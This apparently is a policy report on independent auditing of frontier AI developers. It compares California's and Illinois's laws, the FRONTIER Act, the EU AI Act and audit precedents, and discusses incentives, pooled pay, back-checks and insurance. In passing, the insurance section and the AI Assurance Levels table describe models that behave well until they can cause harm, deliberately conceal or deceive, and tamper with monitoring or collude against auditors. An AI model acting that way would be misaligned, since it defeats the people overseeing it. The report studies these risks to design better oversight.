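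By January 2026 the bill had lost the shield and gained a state commission on AI standards. The Senate's analysis of that draft, *SB 813* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026), names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. According to a letter from the software trade association BSA, amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the provisions for the state to develop its own safety standards. BSA welcomed these changes but still thought a framework for California alone was premature. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws that Newsom signed.

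Older descriptions of SB 813 can mislead readers. For example, the summary at the top of GovBuddy's page includes the commission, which is not in the enacted text further down the page.

### A register of auditors

The second California law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit in California without registering with the state.

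CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the conditions for registered auditors. An auditor can't have a financial or business relationship that would be expected to impair its independence, and it can't audit a system it helped to build. It can't assign anyone to examine work they were responsible for at the company within the past 12 months. An auditor's employees can report misconduct to the state, and the law protects them from retaliation.

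Lawmakers weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer can therefore write a favorable report and apply soon after the audit ends.

Accountants can meet most of the independence and reporting requirements by following their own profession's rules. This avoids two overlapping sets of rules, but it relies on a profession that was still tightening its supervision of SOC 2 audits in 2026.

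The law requires the auditor to give its report to the company it examined but doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe the audit's limits, including any gaps in the auditor's access, so a customer who manages to see it should learn more than they would from a passing result alone.

Registration is weak evidence of quality. An auditor has to supply information about its methods and qualifications, but the law doesn't require the agency to test whether they are any good. The Government Accountability Office was able to register a fake ethics board with a federal department. California will state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must display their registration numbers in their advertisements, and some customers will probably mistake the number for an endorsement.

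### Illinois and the federal limit on state laws

Illinois went further than California in July 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would largely replace such state requirements. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists Illinois's SB 315 among the statutes this clause targets. California's two new laws might largely survive because SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 places its duties on auditors instead of developers. A court would have to decide.

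A single national rule would spare developers from preparing slightly different audits for several states. However, it would replace a requirement that already exists with one that will take time to start. If the government issued its first IVO licence a year after the federal law passed, the largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until two years after passage. The yearly compliance audit would come sooner, within a year of passage for companies that already qualify.

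### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company's main commitments are to set up "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls are working, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

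Under the accord, companies build the controls that the auditor will examine, so it rewards modest controls just as a compliance audit rewards modest promises. A bad finding goes to a committee of the company's board. The directors may take it seriously, since a disaster would also hurt the company, but they answer to its shareholders, not to outsiders who might be harmed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to watch over it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord says it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. Until then, a company that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would mainly risk embarrassment.

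### Europe's outside evaluations and self-assessments

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining developers who break them. The Act itself doesn't require outside evaluators.

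A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 goes further. Developers that sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, and they can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The two main exemptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe enough and for a developer that has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer may qualify for it because it offers too little time and access to attract anyone suitable.

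The Act has a separate system for AI in sensitive uses. These products need a CE mark before they can go on sale, as breast implants do, but for most of them, including hiring tools, the company that makes the product assesses it and signs the declaration itself. A notified body has to take part only in certain cases, such as some systems that identify people by their faces, or AI in a medical device that would need a notified body anyway. In New York City, by contrast, an employer that uses hiring software needs an outside auditor, although the software doesn't need a passing score.

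## Audit designs compared across the cases

The cases differ most in who chose the auditor and whether anybody repeated its work:

| Case | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Force of the certificate | Who sets the scope | Who rechecks | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities, 2004–07 | Bank | Bank | Investors' rules and deal terms require it | Bank picks the loans, agency picks the model | Hardly anyone | Investors |
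| PIP implants | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Legal condition of sale | EU rules and the notified body | Nobody retests the implants | Patients |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, for delegated work | Boeing | Legal condition of flight | FAA rules, with exceptions Boeing requested | FAA, in part | Passengers and crew |
| New drugs in the US | Law names the FDA | Company fees and taxes | Legal condition of sale | Company designs the trials, FDA can object | FDA reanalyses the data | Patients |
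| Gujarat, old rules | Factory | Factory | Factory must file a report | Court and regulator | Hardly anyone | Residents |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Factory must file a report | Court and regulator | Engineering colleges | Residents |
| SOC 2 | Vendor | Vendor | Customers require it | Mostly the vendor | Peer reviewers read the files | Customers and their users |
| New York hiring tools | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Legal condition of use | City rules | City, mostly after complaints | Applicants |
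| Frontier AI evaluators | Developer | Donors and some developers | None | Developer and evaluator negotiate | Nobody routinely | Possibly the public |

In most of these cases, the auditee chose the auditor and nobody independent repeated the measurement. The drug row and the Gujarat trial differ on both counts. The people exposed to most of the harm did not choose the auditor in any of the rows.

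In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in many American industries. They argue that an outside audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

The frontier AI row looks a lot like the SOC 2 row, except that a developer can release its model without a favourable report. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That leaves the developer to judge when a test would be useful.

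### What each design changes for the auditor

Whether it pays an auditor to pass an unsafe product depends on the fees it would lose by refusing, the chance of being traced and the penalty. Each design changes at least one of these three terms:

| Design | Fees lost by refusing | Chance of being traced | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors, pooled pay | Lower | | |
| Back-checks | | Higher | |
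| A supervisor of auditors | | Higher | Higher |
| Mandatory insurance | | Higher, since claims need no proof of a careless audit | Higher, up to the insurer's capital |
| Outside scope, registered tests | | Higher, since a dropped test is visible | |
| Expiry when the model changes | Higher, if the auditee pays | Higher | |
| Graded findings | Lower, if a poor grade doesn't block release | | |
| Right to publish | | Higher | |
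| No legal force | Lower | | Higher, since reputation matters more |

The auditor in the earlier example would lose $10 million in fees by refusing to pass the unsafe product, and $50 million if somebody traced the harm to its audit. If the chance of that happening is 5%, passing the product costs the auditor $2.5 million on average. If a second team repeated one audit in five and spotted a wrongly passed product half the time, the chance of being caught would rise to 14.5%. The average cost of passing would then be $7.25 million, still less than the $10 million lost by refusing.

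If a central body also assigns the auditors, a refusal might cost the auditor only $1 million. An auditor that knows the product is unsafe will then fail it, with or without back-checks. But it may choose not to examine the product properly. Suppose a proper examination costs $2 million and 40% of products are unsafe. An honest audit then costs the auditor $2.4 million on average, including the fees it loses when it fails a product. Skipping the examination and passing everything costs $1 million without back-checks and $2.9 million with them. In this example, the auditor examines the product properly only if there are both central assignment and back-checks.

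### Assigned auditors and pooled pay

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe how pooled pay could work for AI. A law would make developers pay into a fund in advance. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would choose among them for each job. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were technically good enough. A developer could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or a missing qualification but couldn't pick the replacement.

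The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for this design, though it tested assignment, pooled pay and back-checks together. Kalkar and colleagues also draw on weaker precedents. The UK's financial regulator can order a "skilled person" to review a firm at the firm's expense, but sometimes the firm appoints the reviewer. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust keeps the money out of Meta's day-to-day control, but the board still depends on Meta to replenish the trust.

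Funding should not be a serious obstacle. A developer large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Over those three years, a $5 million annual levy would be about 0.15% of that spending. Tech Policy Press notes that many assessors are small and so risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Even a modest fund could make a large difference to them.

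A shortage of evaluators is a harder problem. If only four or five teams can examine a frontier model properly, an administrator has little choice, and a random draw could send a biosecurity group to investigate a training run. Frequent reassignment would also waste what a team has learned about a company. Raji and colleagues cite mixed evidence on rotating the lead partner in financial audits. One study found few benefits overall, but companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change, which suggests that new partners caught some errors. For frontier AI, assignments of two or three years seem more sensible than yearly ones.

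Brundage and colleagues list other alternatives to payment by the auditee in an appendix, including payment by insurers, by business customers in high-stakes sectors or through an industry levy. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention because it rewards auditors more for accuracy than for satisfying the client. But they recommend no model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They wanted progress towards a model by the end of 2026.

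### Why a bounty for violations can backfire

Whoever runs the fund must also decide what to pay auditors for. In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) built a model in which paying auditors for each violation they catch drives the good ones away, even though such payments seem like a good way to make auditors look harder.

Each auditor in the model chooses whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how safe to be. Good tests catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, but they cost the auditor 1 unit more than it can recover from clients. Careless auditors catch nobody. Suppose the government offers a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company caught. Many companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, so the good auditor has nobody to catch and loses 1 unit, while a careless auditor breaks even. Over time auditors stop investing, and companies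 become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the good auditor still catches nobody.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor the 1.2 units and taking the money back from those that miss unsafe behaviour. Under this scheme, when companies respond to good audits by behaving safely, the good auditor gains 0.2 units and the careless one ends up with nothing. The government pays for deterrence even when auditors find no violations.

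The result depends on companies being able to tell good auditors from careless ones. It also requires the government to learn about failures the auditors missed, which is difficult if a model's misbehaviour stays hidden for years. At these values, the payment is too small to sustain good auditors if companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does.

The Gujarat pay scheme avoided the bounty problem because it rewarded readings that matched the back-checks, whether or not the factory was over the limit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with nothing extra for finding more failures.

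### Back-checks when there is no true value

For frontier AI, the closest equivalent to measuring the same chimney twice is probably to give two teams the same transcripts, model version and internal documents, and compare their findings. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the fund for such repeats, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a fairly thorough audit of a frontier developer would cost $1 million or more. Repeating a fifth of such audits in full would add roughly a fifth to the total cost and give more people access to secrets that a rival or a foreign government might want to steal.

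Even so, two teams can miss the same faults. If each overlooks 20% of serious faults and their mistakes are independent, both overlook the same 4%. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, the figure is 12%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that correlated mistakes are likely when an AI auditor shares an underlying model with the agent it examines, because the two may have the same blind spots. Anthropic used Claude to review millions of transcripts of Claude's own behaviour, so a back-check of that search should use a model from another developer, plus human readers for a sample.

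Whether an audit comes as a surprise also matters. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients reported cleaner wards during inspection periods. If a developer doesn't know which of its audits a second team will repeat, it has to keep good records for all of them.

### Supervising the audit firms after Enron

Enron paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and the fear of losing this lucrative client probably helped lead Andersen to approve accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it must publish reports on its findings. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but they must also pay fees to support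 the board.

There is decent evidence that this helped. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that the new regime reached at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once the regime covered it, which suggests that they found the accounts more believable. They could have trusted the accounts more even if the audits had not improved, but *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* found better audits where the board could inspect. It compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries whose governments kept the inspectors out. Those countries may differ in other ways, so this is not conclusive either.

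The latest inspection results show how hard it is to judge a supervisor from outside. In 2022 and 2023, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, it fell from 37% to 5% in two years. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, writes in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the earlier trend would have produced a figure between 14% and 17%.

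The audits may really have improved that much. But the SEC had also replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings the inspectors had proposed, but calls this speculative. Firms can challenge draft findings in confidence, so the public can't see whether any were removed.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, sometimes have another team redo an audit, and fine auditors or revoke their credentials. To make capture harder, they suggest that several governments appoint its board and that many members come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

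Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that a government able to second-guess AI auditors wouldn't need to outsource the audits. This seems too strong, because checking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than doing all of them, though the supervisor would still need some very good ones. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American audit systems and found that public bodies did more of the work themselves where the possible harm was large, the risk uncertain and the information sensitive. They did not measure which system worked best. They roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff to oversee advanced AI.

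### Weil's case for mandatory insurance

Weil would replace the auditor with an insurer. A law would require each frontier developer to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. The insurer would examine the developer, or hire specialists to do it, and set a premium. It would lose money on claims if it charged too little for the risk, and lose the developer to another insurer if it charged too much. It could also require the developer to fix a problem to keep its cover.

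Unlike a liability shield, the proposal leaves the developer fully liable. It also makes liability matter for harms larger than the developer could afford to pay for. A company worth $50 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cause $60 billion or $200 billion of damage, because either would bankrupt it. An insurer that has promised to cover part of the damage beyond what the company can pay does have a financial reason to care.

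Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which Weil traces to an electrical testing bureau founded in 1894. In Weil's view, UL earned its authority over the decades when it answered to the fire insurers who had backed it and who covered the losses when it made mistakes. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but the arrangement still works because a product like a toaster mostly endangers the people who buy it. AI can also hurt people who never chose to use it. If a model attacks a hospital's computers, neither the developer nor its customer may suffer much, so customers have less reason to insist on safety.

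Car insurance is the other precedent. Almost every American state makes car owners insure against harm to others, and the insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians don't choose which car a driver buys, but the driver's insurer may have to pay a pedestrian it injures. Weil argues that this keeps the ratings honest. The example shows that insurers will pay for safety research that protects outsiders, but not that they would do equally well with a technology that has little accident history.

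Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had a record of losses and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can charge extra when they are unsure, which gives a developer a reason to make its models easier to evaluate. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company, and a major new training run or the release of a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment. Weil thinks Congress could add all this by amending the FRONTIER Act.

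Weil concedes that insurance cannot handle the worst catastrophes. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any group of insurers could pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its insurer has $10 billion in capital. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can lose only $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year and its premium would reflect about 1% of the expected harm.

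Weil therefore adds other measures for these risks. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, and the government would keep some direct oversight. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss. Weil argues that ordinary insurance would still help, because the security and monitoring that prevent smaller losses also make a catastrophe less likely.

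That is plausible for theft and cyberattacks, but less so for a model that behaves well until it can do serious harm. Brundage and many colleagues, including Weil, think insurance is most useful for the operational risks of using AI systems and less so for the deeper uncertainties of frontier development.

An insurer can also profit for years from underpricing a rare risk. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has a 90% chance of not happening in the next ten, and by then the managers who underpriced it may have collected their bonuses and left. The government can't know whether an insurer has enough capital unless it has some idea how large the losses could be. This is a problem for Weil's claim that the government would only need to check that insurers are solvent, without judging AI models. American life insurers, which also risk their own capital, moved into bonds with inflated private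 ratings when this reduced the capital they had to hold.

Insurers may already be exposed to some of these losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, and that courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous. Even without a mandate, clearer policies would help insurers notice what they have agreed to pay for.

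### Letting someone else set the scope

A regulator or standards body, rather than the auditee, could set an audit's minimum scope, and the auditor could add to it. HireVue, which sells automated job assessments, controlled the scope of a voluntary audit. Raji and colleagues report that the audit looked at documents for only one of the company's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue also managed what the public heard about the result.

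Official scopes can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says New York's hiring-tool law appears to have had this problem. But if the scope is very broad, such as checking whether a large platform is "safe", the auditor has no clear question to answer. Raji and colleagues suggest tying audits to specific legal duties where these exist.

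Brundage and colleagues would have audits of frontier developers start with the whole company. An audit that covers only the best-known model can miss a riskier one that staff use internally. A company can also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. The audit report should list what the auditor left out and whether the reason was lack of time, irrelevance or the company's refusal to give access. A statement such as "we did not examine internal models" takes almost no effort to include and gives a buyer something specific to ask about.

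Evaluators could also register their tests in advance, as drug companies do with trials. An evaluator would record which abilities it will test, how many attempts the model gets and what result would count as dangerous. Publishing the plan beforehand could let a developer train its model to pass, so the evaluator could instead leave it with a regulator and publish it with the results. The evaluator should still be free to investigate surprises, provided it says which tests it added later.

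### Expiry when the model changes

Boeing made MCAS four times as powerful without repeating its failure analyses. A certificate that expired after a major design change would have required someone to review the system again. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each audit finding about an AI system to a particular version, set of connected tools and use. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing areas such as management once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident when it happens, and using software to monitor daily changes.

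There is not yet an agreed standard for how large a change should invalidate an audit finding. Developers update their products constantly, and a small change to a safety filter can matter more than a new model. If every update required a full audit, evaluators would have little time for anything else. Europe's shortage of notified bodies shows how disruptive it can be to renew many certificates at once.

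A sensible compromise would cancel a finding automatically after a few listed events, such as removing a safeguard or giving the model internet access, and let the auditor clear smaller changes quickly. But when the audited company pays the auditor, more frequent reviews also give the auditor more fees to lose, so having findings expire works better when auditors are paid from a pooled fund.

### Graded findings and the four AI Assurance Levels

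A pass/fail certificate doesn't distinguish a product that barely passed from one that passed easily. A graded report gives the reader more information and lets an auditor give a poor grade without blocking the product's sale. However, credit ratings had many grades and still failed badly. When a rule favors one grade, as capital rules favored AAA, people will push for that grade.

The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence a reader can have in the audit. An auditor could reach the highest level and still conclude that a company is very unsafe.

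| Level | The work | What it can detect | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months testing one system, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months of work with internal records and staff interviews, repeating some of the company's tests | Negligence, cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
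| 3, high | Several years of access to everything, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| 4, very high | Constant verification, down to the hardware, by several teams | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

They estimate very roughly that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels might cost several million dollars a year. At level 3, someone other than the auditee must pay. In January 2026 they recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced, but thought the higher levels were not yet feasible.

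METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic that autumn used staff interviews and internal data, as a level 2 audit would, but it did not cover the whole company's safety practices.

These levels would help a customer see that a three-week test cannot rule out fraud. But nobody has shown that different teams working at the same level catch similar numbers of faults. Without such evidence, the level mainly describes the auditor's effort and access. A purchasing department might also require "level 2" as a mark of approval without reading the conclusion.

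### The auditor's right to publish

A developer gains less from pressuring an evaluator that can publish a bad finding anyway. Publication also lets other experts spot weak work, which makes it more likely that someone will trace a mistake to the auditor. Delve's customers could not compare hundreds of confidential reports until somebody leaked them.

A report published in full could help someone steal a model or help a competitor build one, and staff may say less to an evaluator who can quote them. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and give the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. METR's arrangement with Anthropic adds a useful protection by letting METR say whether a redaction affected its conclusions. Someone outside the company should also be able to review disputed redactions.

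An evaluator with the right to publish may still stay silent if it fears a lawsuit. A developer could sue over a report that hurt its share price, and a small nonprofit might not be able to afford to defend itself, even if it would win. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow accepted methods, but they warn against rules under which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. Their proposed protection would be narrower than the FRONTIER Act's protection for IVOs, which covers even careless work.

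### Removing the certificate's legal force

The most direct way to stop an auditor from selling permits is to make its certificate less useful as a permit. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act was meant to do this by removing credit ratings from federal rules. It is hard to tell how much this improved the ratings, because state insurance rules kept using them and many investors still wanted them. Aducanumab is a more encouraging example, since several large hospitals and insurers evaluated the drug themselves and declined it.

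Small customers may not have the expertise to do this, and large ones may create a new permit, as they did with SOC 2. Removing an audit's legal force can also remove the reason to gather evidence, as it would for drug trials. A frontier developer might not commission an audit if no law or customer required one.

A law can avoid some of this by requiring the audit but giving no reward for a favourable result, as the FRONTIER Act mostly would. Liability shields do reward one. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way the developer could not plausibly have prevented.
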